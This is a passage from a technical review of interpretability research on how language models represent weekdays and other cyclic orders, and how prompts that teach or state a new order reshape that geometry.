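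Wurgaft and colleagues also found a result on uncertainty that fits spokes better than a continuous ring. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add intervals of up to 20 days and grouped the activations by interval length. Longer intervals made the model less certain of its answer. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder. Here too, uncertainty changed which circle the activation was on, not its position between two days.

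The uncertainty comes from a difficult sum in one case and from a sentence about two possible days in the other. But both results agree with Olah's picture of a circle, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. A sentence only half about Monday would activate Monday more weakly without turning it into another day.

### Weekdays in ordinary web text

To look for meanings other than time and uncertainty, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and projected the rest onto it, again at layer 28.

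The gaps between weekdays initially appeared to be full of activations. The typical distance of an activation from its own day's centre was 0.65 times the circle's radius, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the seven groups overlapped.

But a point in a gap does not necessarily represent anything between two days. The words before "Monday" could move the activation in the plane for reasons unrelated to the day, in which case they should move "Tuesday" or "Friday" in the same way. To test this, the researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days. They then subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes any movement that all seven share. Subtracting the average would not remove a rotation, because rotating the whole circle about its centre does not change the average.

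After the subtraction, the typical distance fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The shared movement therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the squared scatter. Context moves the whole circle and changes its size somewhat, but it hardly rotates the days towards their neighbours.

This test is broader than the others because it doesn't require anyone to guess what the gaps might mean. It also addresses the possible objection that the artificial sentences were too simple to produce intermediate activations. However, the excerpts end in the weekday, so they leave out times that come after it, as they often do in English ("Monday night"). Longer excerpts wouldn't help, because the activation at "Monday" can't reflect a word that comes later. The excerpts also leave out words such as "weekend", which could occupy a gap even if no weekday ever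 does.

Reading the activation later in the sentence would avoid the problem with "Monday night", but in the web text, the circle shrank to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday, and the day was usually hard to identify. This shrinkage is also a reason for some caution about the uncertainty test, which had to read the activation at the full stop. The test's short sentences keep the weekday prominent, but longer texts might not.

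### What a continuous quantity looks like

Weekdays may be a poor choice for testing whether representations are continuous in general, because there are only seven of them and each is a separate token. Gupta and colleagues make this point and don't claim that the positions between values are meaningless on other curves.

Unlike weekdays, the mean of a set of numbers has real intermediate values, so it allows a more direct test of in-between positions. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers scattered around a mean. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve, ordered by mean. Steering along this curve changed the predicted mean and spread the predictions out less than steering in a straight line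 did.

The researchers also trained linear probes to recognise particular means. They could closely approximate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, without further training. This is evidence about the directions in which the model's activations can be read, not direct evidence about their positions. But the weekday circle lacks this kind of evidence. A prompt can produce a mean of 350, so researchers can compare their interpolation with the model's own activations.

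Ages could provide a similar test. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their spline through the centroids for all 91 ages, but one could fit it to every other age and check whether it passes close to the centroids left out. Colours would also be a good choice, since text can describe many shades between two named colours, but Gupta and colleagues leave that experiment for future work. It would also help to interpret the steps between weekdays. If colours showed the same steps at layer 2, the steps would be better evidence of how models process any two inputs than of whether a concept is continuous.

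## What happens to the circle when a prompt teaches a new order by example?

The calendar circle remains, and a second circle in the new order appears alongside it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, scrambled the seven days, placed them on a new ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B long prompts made of neighbouring pairs from that ring. The calendar order still occupied the first two principal components, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. But with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order. Researchers disagree about whether the new circle helps produce these predictions or is largely a side effect of copying from the prompt.

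### Learning a map from a walk

Park and colleagues first used words with no obvious order, such as "apple", "sand" and "math". They placed 16 words at random on a 4×4 grid and linked each word to the ones directly beside, above and below it. This forms a graph, with the words as its nodes. The prompt gives the model only the sequence of words from a random walk on this graph, not the grid itself. The walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, so a prompt might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera".

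As the walk grew longer, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and computed the principal components of these averages. With enough context, the 16 averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which they attribute to the walk visiting the central words more often.

For rings, the prompts used random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. On one such ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits. By about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

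To measure how well the activations match a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words are close together. It is also zero if all the words collapse to a single point, so the researchers repeated the analysis after centring the activations and dividing them by their standard deviation. The results were noisier but similar.

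Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, using walks of 1,400 tokens. The model's accuracy, defined as the total probability it gives to valid next words, reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 tokens.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They found the same sequence in Llama 3.2 1B, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They concluded that reorganising its representations allows the model to do the task. But the timing would be the same if a common cause affected the geometry first and the predictions later.

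### Seven days in a scrambled order

Suppose the new ring runs Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday and back to Monday. Monday's neighbours are now Thursday and Friday, and no two consecutive calendar days are next to each other. The prompt could contain a short walk on this ring, such as "Monday Thursday Sunday Thursday Monday Friday Tuesday". It could instead contain pairs of neighbours, as in the experiment, such as "Saturday Tuesday", "Monday Friday" and "Thursday Sunday". Both formats show which days are neighbours without stating the order as a rule.

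To represent the new ring, the model has to move the days relative to one another, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that context in web text mostly moved all seven days together.

Park and colleagues examined the weekdays at layer 21. In the first two components, the days stayed in calendar order around a circle, so lines joining neighbours in the prompt's new order crossed the circle and formed a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a ring.

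At the start of the prompt, the model favoured each day's calendar neighbours. This preference fell very quickly as the examples contradicted it, then faded slowly. With more examples, the model gave the new neighbours higher probability and came to follow the new ring. For comparison, choosing at random among the seven days would give an accuracy of 29%, and following the calendar perfectly would give 0% on the ring in the example.

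A single energy value for the whole activation would not reveal the two circles. The table shows this value for evenly spaced days on the example ring. Each value is the energy of the seven links divided by the total for all 21 pairs of days, so the size of the arrangement doesn't matter.

| Arrangement | Energy of the new ring's links, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Calendar circle only | 0.54 |
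| New circle only | 0.11 |
| Both circles, equally large, in separate planes | 0.33 |
| No order | 0.33 |

The energy is almost exactly the same for two equally large circles as for no order. Park and colleagues also computed it separately for different components and found that the decrease occurred in the third and fourth.

Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that ordinary text produces a fainter second weekday circle, which has the same order as the example ring, in reverse. If a prompt taught this ring, the third and fourth components might show it even if the model had learned nothing from the prompt, so a control without the prompt matters. Only one of the 23 rings that place no calendar neighbours side by side matches the second circle exactly, so a random scramble would rarely cause the full problem. The fall in energy as the prompt grew is also evidence that the examples changed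 the representation.

### A larger circle is not necessarily the one in use

Principal component analysis ranks components by variance, which depends on the size of an arrangement. If the calendar circle has twice the radius of the new one, it has four times the variance along each of its components, so those components come first. Later layers could still rely on the smaller circle, because their weights can amplify some directions and ignore others. The weekday experiment shows that a component's rank is a poor guide to whether the model uses it, since the model came to follow the new order while the calendar order still had the larger variance.

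The result also limits Park and colleagues' proposed explanation, that the model implicitly minimises the Dirichlet energy as it reads the prompt. They prove that if the activations minimise this energy while still varying by set amounts along several directions, the first two components reproduce the standard two-dimensional drawing of the graph. For unrelated words on a grid or ring, the components closely matched this drawing, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. For weekdays, the new ring appears only in the third and fourth components, so any minimisation affects just part of the activation.

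To test whether the model uses the new geometry, Park and colleagues ran an intervention on unrelated words. They replaced the first two components of the activation at the prompt's last word with those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. Replacing three components raised the figure to 77%. They call the causal relationship strong but incomplete.

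They did not report the same intervention for weekdays, where it would be more informative. One could move Monday to Tuesday's position in only the third and fourth components and see whether the model predicts Tuesday's neighbours on the new ring. Doing the same in the first two components would show whether the calendar circle still affects the answer.

### Copying pairs and mixing neighbours

A model can predict a valid next word without representing the whole graph. If "Thursday" has followed "Monday" before, the model can safely predict "Thursday" when "Monday" appears again as the first day of a pair. Arditi argues that a well-known mechanism of this kind explains both the predictions and the geometry.

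The mechanism involves an induction circuit, formed by two kinds of attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. An induction head then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current word and copies them into the prediction.

Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it as a full explanation. For a graph with n nodes, they assumed that a copying model would succeed as soon as a node had appeared in the context, which after l tokens has the probability

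1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With seven days, the probability that a given day has already appeared exceeds 95% after 20 tokens. Neither this probability curve nor one requiring two appearances fitted the model's accuracy on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but a real induction circuit could need many repetitions before it outweighs the model's other predictions.

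Arditi tested copying more directly by switching off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on the 4×4 grid. To find the relevant heads, Arditi ran the model on repeated random sequences and ranked all 1,024 heads by how closely their attention followed each of the two patterns.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the grid |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 |
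| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 |

Removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but left the grid visible, so a clear grid is not enough for good predictions. The grid did lose its shape when the 32 strongest previous-token heads were removed.

Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word with the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, a word's activation then contains a bit of each of its neighbours. In a toy version, each word i starts with a random vector eᵢ and becomes

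eᵢ + average of the vectors of i's neighbours

The principal components of the 16 vectors showed no grid before mixing, but they did after one round. The real activations were also consistent with mixing. When "math" followed "plane", for example, its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

Applying the same rule to the example ring suggests how weekdays could end up with two circles. Thursday and Friday are on the far side of the calendar circle from Monday, so adding their average moves Monday almost to the centre, and the circle shrinks to 10% of its original radius. On a circle in the new order, Thursday and Friday are Monday's two neighbours, so adding their average moves Monday outwards, and the circle grows to 162% of its original radius.

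At full strength, mixing would therefore nearly erase the calendar circle, but Park and colleagues did not observe this. In a prompt made of pairs, only the second day of each pair reliably comes after a neighbour, so mixing is about half as strong on average. The calendar circle then shrinks to 55% of its original size and the new one grows to 131%, so the calendar circle stays larger if it started out at least 2.4 times as large as the new one. The simple rule can thus reproduce the order of the components, but this calculation is not evidence that the model works this way. Arditi's experiments covered only the grid.

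The toy rule also leaves out most of the model. Real attention heads transform the information they copy rather than simply adding one word's vector to another's. Arditi points out that previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), two of whom worked on the original study with Park, offer a possible answer to the question of timing in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They analyse a simplified transformer with a generalised form of induction head, in which the current word determines which earlier words each layer attends to. Each layer replaces a word's representation with a weighted average over a set of words, then transforms each token further. They prove that the representations approach stable values as the prompt grows, and that the remaining error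 at token k is at most a constant divided by √k. A prompt 16 times as long therefore reduces this bound to a quarter.

Repeated averaging removes differences between neighbours faster than it removes gradual changes across the graph. The most gradual changes last longest, and they produce the ring or the grid. Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions about attention account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. Their main analysis leaves out the running sum of the residual stream, so it can't predict how much of the calendar circle should remain.

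### Is the geometry only a by-product?

Jack Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replied to Arditi with an experiment that removes the geometry. Ransome used ten runs with the same grid of words to find a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid. Removing this subspace from the activations lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no noticeable effect (89.7%).

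Ransome then switched off what the post calls copy heads. With the top 32 off, accuracy was 28%. Removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the model relies mostly on these heads to do the task, and that the heads work partly through the geometry.

The random subspace is a weak control, however. Ransome's subspace contains the directions in which the words' average activations differ most, so removing it also makes the words harder to tell apart. A model that is less certain whether the current word is "apple" or "bird" will make worse predictions even if it only copies. A fairer control would remove a subspace that distinguishes the words equally well but does not contain the grid. The intervention of Park and colleagues has a similar problem, because moving a word to another word's position may also cause the later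 layers to process it as a different word.

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed two graphs in one prompt. Each 100-token stretch came from a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a 16-node ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the two graphs were equally common, the activations in Llama 3.1 8B showed the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular planes, much like the two weekday circles. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

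This argument needs a further control, because principal components are always perpendicular and that part of the result is therefore guaranteed. Applying Arditi's mixing rule to the combined links of both graphs would also help, by showing whether the two shapes appear separately. The study's energy values add little support. For the ring, the normalised energy rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, although a better match should have lowered it.

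Kowalyshyn and colleagues also paired grid and ring prompts that ended in the same word, and patched the activation at this last word from one run into the other. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch to the other graph). The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The nearly complete switch at layer 30 is unsurprising because that layer is so close to the output.

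A separate analysis, meant to rule out copying, covered only links that had never appeared in the prompt receiving the patch. The patch made these links more likely from layer 26 onwards. But the patched activation came from a run on the other graph, where the model could have seen and copied those links.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment depends less on individual links. They averaged the difference between activations on grid and ring prompts, then added five times this average to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. A random direction of the same size moved them 2%, and a direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore has some general signal for which graph the prompt uses. They conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together, which fits the evidence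 better than either explanation alone.

### How the form of the prompt changes the geometry

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the path that activations follow from one token to the next, rather than the arrangement of each word's average activation. They measured the angle between each step and the next. Smaller angles mean a straighter path, which may make the next activation easier to predict. They defined straightening as how much the average angle decreases from the first layer to a later one.

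In one experiment, Gemma 2 27B received random walks of up to 1,024 tokens on a 6×6 grid, with new five-word walks inserted near the start or near the end. Near the end, the model gave valid neighbours clearly higher logits than other words. The paths through layers 15 to 25 were also three quarters of a standard deviation straighter than near the start. Across five prompt lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the logits of valid neighbours, but two quantities that both rise over five points will usually correlate strongly.

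In another condition, the same five-word walk had already appeared once near the start of the prompt. This made almost no difference to the logits or the straightening, and Hosseini and colleagues interpret that as evidence that the model isn't relying only on copying. The result is weak evidence against an induction circuit, however. A 6×6 grid has 60 links, or 120 possible steps counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 tokens already contains each step about eight times. One more example of each would hardly affect a mechanism that copies individual steps.

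The same study also used prompts made of separate questions and answers, such as matching countries with their capitals. In these prompts, straightening appeared mainly in the repeated parts of the template and did not vary with whether the model could solve the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of prompt. Results from a continuous walk may therefore not apply to the weekday prompts, which consist of separate pairs.

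The form of the prompt also affects whether a model can use what it has learned. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, even though the geometry was about equally clear in both cases.

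In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then several examples of a hidden rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. Their accuracy was around 40% on the 4×4 grid and often lower elsewhere. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids. When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some of the open models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash made almost no mistakes. The models could therefore apply the rule when told the layout, but often could not when they had to learn it from a walk.

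## What happens when a prompt states a new order outright?

When a user states a new weekday order as a rule, a large model can arrange the days in that order by the time it answers. David and Fomin gave Gemma 4 31B new orders, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday, and read its activation at the last token of the prompt. The days lay around a circle in the new order, with no clear trace of the calendar order. But the calendar order remained in the activation at the weekday's own token. The new circle could therefore be a rearranged representation of the week, or it could reflect the answer the model is about to give.

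Each prompt began with a "redefined calendar" in which the normal order does not apply, followed by a numbered list of the seven days in random order. It then repeated the full cycle with arrows between the days, including one from the last day back to the first, followed by a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" For each day, David and Fomin combined six wordings with intervals of one to six steps and averaged the 36 activations into one centroid. They took the activations from the layer three quarters of the way through each model, which is layer 45 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B.

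### Scoring an arrangement by its distances

David and Fomin scored the arrangements with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. Researchers summarise a representation as a table of distances between the responses to different stimuli, then test a theory by comparing this table with the one the theory predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

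Here the responses are the centroids, after subtraction of their mean. The dissimilarity of items i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(angle between centroids i and j)

and a ring of N items predicts a distance of

Tᵢⱼ = min( |i − j|, N − |i − j| )

where i and j are positions in the order under test. The score is the Spearman correlation between D and T over all pairs, which compares the ranks of the values and not their sizes.

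Suppose a prompt puts the four seasons in the order spring, autumn, summer, winter, and the centroids form a square in that order. Neighbours then have a dissimilarity of 1, and opposite corners 2.

| Pair | Measured dissimilarity | Steps in the new order | Steps in the calendar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, summer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spring, autumn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring, winter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summer, autumn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
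| Summer, winter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autumn, winter | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The score is 1 for the new order and −0.5 for the calendar order. Four items can form only three different rings, and a perfect version of one always scores −0.5 against each of the others, so the negative score doesn't mean that the model avoids the calendar order. If we choose the new order at random from the three rings, the average score against the calendar order is zero.

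The same average holds for seven days, but the score for a single random order typically differs from zero by about 0.27. Averaging over ten orders, as David and Fomin did, reduces this chance variation to about 0.08.

If the mean were not subtracted, the new order would be easy to overlook, because the average cosine similarity was 0.986 between neighbours in the new order and 0.979 between neighbours in the calendar before that step.

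### The new order at the end of the prompt

The table gives the scores for Gemma 4 31B when it had to answer immediately, averaged over ten random orders.

| Concept | New order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Months | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Clock hours | 0.82 | −0.05 |

The scores for the usual order are about what one would expect if that order had no effect on the distances, although chance variation could mask a weak effect.

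As a check, David and Fomin compared a prompt that stated the normal weekday order with one that stated a scrambled order. With the scrambled prompt, the centroids scored 0.84 for the scrambled order and −0.04 for the calendar order. With the normal prompt, they scored 0.87 for the calendar order and −0.10 for the scrambled order. The centroids had therefore moved, which rules out one fixed arrangement that happens to fit both orders.

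The new order still scored higher than the calendar when the prompt didn't ask about steps. The difference was 0.52 when the prompt only mentioned a day and 0.46 when it asked for a short story. In Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, both differences were 0.41. All of these are well above zero but much smaller than Gemma's difference of 0.90 in the main experiment.

Both models also followed the new order when answering single-step questions, which they always got right. Accuracy across intervals of one to six steps was 57% in Gemma and 44% in Qwen, which implies about 48% and 33% for intervals of two or more steps. Both models remained close to perfect on the same intervals in the normal calendar. When they wrote out each step in the new order, as instructed, accuracy rose to 100% in Gemma and 99% in Qwen.

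The errors suggest that the models can find the next day in the stated list but have trouble counting further without writing the steps down. Two steps should be little harder than one if the models could move freely around the new circle.

### Cycles, lines and trees from the same seven days

A rule can also change the kind of shape that the days form. David and Fomin described the seven weekdays as a cycle, as a line or as a tree, in which one day is the "parent" of two others and each of these is the parent of two more. They then asked neutral questions and measured the effective dimension of the centroids,

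(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. The value is 1 for a straight line, 2 for an evenly spaced flat circle, and at most 6 for seven points.

| Rule | Score: Gemma 4 31B | Score: Qwen 3.5 27B | Dimension: Gemma 4 31B | Dimension: Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weekday's own token) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Cycle | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Line | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
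| Tree | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The first three scores measure the fit to a ring, and the last measures whether days on the same level of the tree lie close together. Stating a linear order in the prompt opened the ring in Gemma, but only partly in Qwen. The new "circle" for the cycle has a dimension of about 4, so it is far from flat.

The centroids' geometry is less tree-like than its score suggests. Parents and children should be close together in a tree, but David and Fomin found that they were the furthest apart, and they do not claim that the geometry reproduces the whole tree. The centroids mainly separate into layers. With seven days, the wording alone is enough to identify each day's layer, because the top day appears only as a parent, the bottom four only as children, and the two between them as both. A model could use these roles to separate the layers without representing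 which day is whose parent.

Larger trees are stronger evidence because they have several middle layers whose words all play both roles. In a tree of 31 nouns, the scores were 0.73 for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen. The nouns are ordinary words such as "apple", "river" and "chair". The paper calls them "meaning-free" tokens, though they do have meanings and lack only a familiar order or hierarchy. The model must therefore get their arrangement from the prompt.

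Whether a list of days forms a closed ring depends on how the prompt connects its ends. David and Fomin divided the distance between the last and first days by the typical distance between neighbours, so a ratio near 1 indicates a closed ring. In Gemma, the ratio was 2.09 for a plain numbered list and 2.19 when the prompt named the first and last days together without relating them. It fell to 1.47 when the prompt stated that the last position leads to the first, without naming the two days side by side, and to 1.09 when such a statement put the two days next to each other.

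In Gemma, then, the stated relation matters, not just how close together the words are. In Qwen, the statement about positions made little difference (1.85, compared with 1.96 for the plain list), so the effect there seems to need both days in the same sentence.

### Swapping one day for another

To test whether the model uses the day's representation, David and Fomin replaced the activation at the weekday's token with that of another weekday in the same context. Suppose the new order puts Thursday right after Monday and Friday right after Tuesday. If the question asks for one step after Monday and we replace Monday's activation with Tuesday's, the answer should change from Thursday to Friday. With the normal calendar in the prompt, the same replacement should change the answer from Tuesday to Wednesday.

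In Gemma 4 31B, both predictions held in every run at the best layers, for 42 pairs of days in each of two random orders. A random vector of the same length produced the predicted answer only as often as guessing would. Replacing the number of steps in the question also changed the answer as predicted.

The experiment shows that the model reads the day from its token and then applies the order in the prompt, but not that it uses the circle to apply this order. An induction circuit would give the same result, because after the change from Monday to Tuesday it would find Tuesday in the list and copy Friday. David and Fomin accept that their test identifies where in the network the day matters, but not which geometric direction carries the effect. They see the test as ruling out a fixed lookup table. It does rule out a table stored in the weights, but not a lookup in the prompt.

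The smaller models' results are another reason to separate the answers from the geometry. The table shows the scores for the new and usual orders, and the success rate of the day swap under each order at the layer where it worked best.

| Model | Weekdays: new / usual | Months: new / usual | Day swap: new / usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 / −0.06 | 0.59 / 0.23 | 90% / 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.31 | 89% / 48% |
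| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 / −0.03 | 0.54 / 0.14 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 / −0.03 | 0.81 / 0.05 | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 73% / 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.19 | 89% / 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 / −0.01 | 0.71 / 0.12 | 100% / 100% |

In Qwen 3.5 9B, the weekday representations at the last token fit calendar order much better than the new order, but after a swap the model still gave the next day in the new order 89% of the time. The model therefore doesn't need a clear circle in the new order to give one-step answers. In the smaller models, the swap worked only in early layers, where inserting the vector at a neighbouring token could have the same effect. Success rates in those models are therefore weaker evidence of where the model reads the day.

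David and Fomin conclude that even small models form a rough version of the new order, while only larger ones use it cleanly. The largest model in each family has the highest scores for the new order, but scores don't rise steadily with size among the smaller models. The weekday score falls from Qwen 4B to Qwen 9B, and the month score hardly changes among the three smaller Gemma models. The smallest Gemma also scores far higher on weekdays than Qwen 9B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

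### Why the calendar circle stayed dominant in the earlier experiment

When Park and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B a new order through pairs of neighbouring days, the two leading components still showed the days as a circle in calendar order. Their experiment differs from David and Fomin's in several ways, and researchers have tested only some of these differences.

| Difference | Park and colleagues | David and Fomin | Has anyone tested it? |
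|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the new order | Many example pairs | A stated rule | Not with the same model and token |
| Token | The weekday's own | The last in the prompt | Yes, in Gemma 4 31B |
| Measure | Leading components | All distances | Yes, on David and Fomin's activations |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | In part |

The choice of measure is the least likely explanation. For one of the new weekday orders, David and Fomin computed Gemma's score from two components, three components and the full activation, and got 0.81, 0.85 and 0.82 respectively. The new order therefore did appear in the leading components in their experiment.

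The choice of token clearly affects the result. David and Fomin's prompts state the rule before the question, so the model has already processed the new order when it reaches the weekday in the question. The days still kept their calendar order at that token, and the new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. If David and Fomin had read the activation at the weekday, they would have found much the same result as Park and colleagues.

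However, the token can't be the whole explanation. In a prompt made of pairs, the model predicts the second day of a pair from the activation at the first, which is both the weekday's own token and the last token before the answer. The calendar circle was still larger there, at layer 21 of 32. One possible reason is that the weekday token's embedding already contains the calendar order, while the last token in David and Fomin's prompts is not a weekday and receives information about the day only through attention.

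The result also depends on the model. David and Fomin tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as well and found almost no trace of the new weekday order at the last token (a score of 0.08). In another study, examples produced a visible second circle in this model. A stated rule therefore doesn't always reshape the geometry more than examples do, although the two studies read different tokens.

Evidence on rules and examples comes mainly from tests with unrelated words. Lepori and colleagues found an advantage for stating a grid outright, but it was in accuracy, not geometry. Their words also had no stored order to overcome. The grid became less clear when the same words appeared in the later examples of a task. So an arrangement that is visible in one part of a prompt may be weaker in another, even when it doesn't conflict with a stored order.

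A direct test would give one large model the same new weekday order twice, once as a rule and once as pairs, and each time read the model's representations at both the weekday's token and the last token.

### How ordinary context moves a word

The changes that context makes at a word's own token are usually much smaller than a reordering of the week. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied such changes in 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in prompts about properties such as a word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in the property prompt.

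Context moved words in different directions, and the leading principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these shifts. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models reported in detail. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones.

The pattern of shifts was partly the same across models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between shifts in one model to predict, better than chance, how context would move other words in a second model.

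This may be compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that web text moves all seven weekdays together, despite the apparent conflict, because Hu and colleagues used a far more varied vocabulary. Seven words that occur in very similar sentences could shift almost equally even if "Monday" and "anger" do not. Weekdays presumably also have close neighbours in meaning, which would make them harder to move, though neither study tested this.

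The prompts of Hu and colleagues bring out one aspect of a word without contradicting what the model has learned about it, so they don't show what happens when someone states that Monday follows Wednesday. They still make it less surprising that the calendar order persists at the weekday's token, since most contexts don't require a different order.

### Does the stored order give way?

David and Fomin write that the stored structure "gives way the moment the context contradicts it". This is a fair description of the last token in their large models, but it is too strong for the whole model, because the calendar order remains at the weekday's token after the contradiction.

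The activation at the last token may also reflect the answer the model is about to give. By about 70% of the way through the layers, the answer was largely settled, and swapping the day no longer changed it. David and Fomin measured the geometry slightly later, at 75%, where the activation probably represents much of the output.

However, a simple version of this explanation fails. Suppose the last activation encodes only the answer, and each answer has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. If the model always answered correctly, the questions about any given day would have each of the other six days as the answer equally often. Each day's centroid would then be an average of the other six answers, so all the centroids would be equally far apart and would not form a circle.

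The model's real answers are less accurate, and their errors could make the centroids follow the new order. If the model spread its answers evenly over the next three days in the new order, whatever the interval, neighbouring days would share two of their three answers, days two steps apart would share one, and days three steps apart would share none. The centroids would then score a perfect 1 for the new order, even though the answer directions themselves have no order.

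This explanation has more trouble accounting for one-step questions, because Gemma answered them all correctly, yet its score for the new order from these questions alone was 0.67. The model could still have given slightly more probability to days near the correct one in the new order. Comparing the distances between centroids with the distances between the model's output probabilities would show how much of the circle these probabilities explain.

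Other results suggest that the upcoming answer accounts for part of the effect. When Gemma could reason before answering, the next token was the start of its reasoning instead of the answer. At that point, the difference between the scores for the new and calendar orders was 0.58, compared with 0.90 when it had to answer immediately. The difference also shrank when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a story. But it didn't disappear in any of these cases, so the last token seems to contain some information about the new order beyond the next answer.

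David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new circle from the prompt or rearranges the stored one. The results with nouns show that the model can build an arrangement without a stored order. For weekdays, either process could produce the same geometry.

### Reasoning against a familiar order

Behavioural evidence also suggests that a stored order can persist when a prompt contradicts it. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies orders with two ends, such as animals by weight or US states by population, and distinguishes two strategies for comparing items. In the "geometric" strategy, a person or model compares ranks learned earlier, so items further apart in the order are easier to tell apart. In the "algebraic" strategy, the person or model works through the given statements one by one, so comparing items further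 apart takes more steps and makes errors more likely.

In one experiment, 99 people read eight statements that ordered nine animals by weight, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", and then decided which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements matched the real weights for 49 participants and followed a shuffled order for the other 50. People given the shuffled order were less accurate, and they made more mistakes and took longer when the two animals were further apart. People given the real order were more accurate when the animals were further apart.

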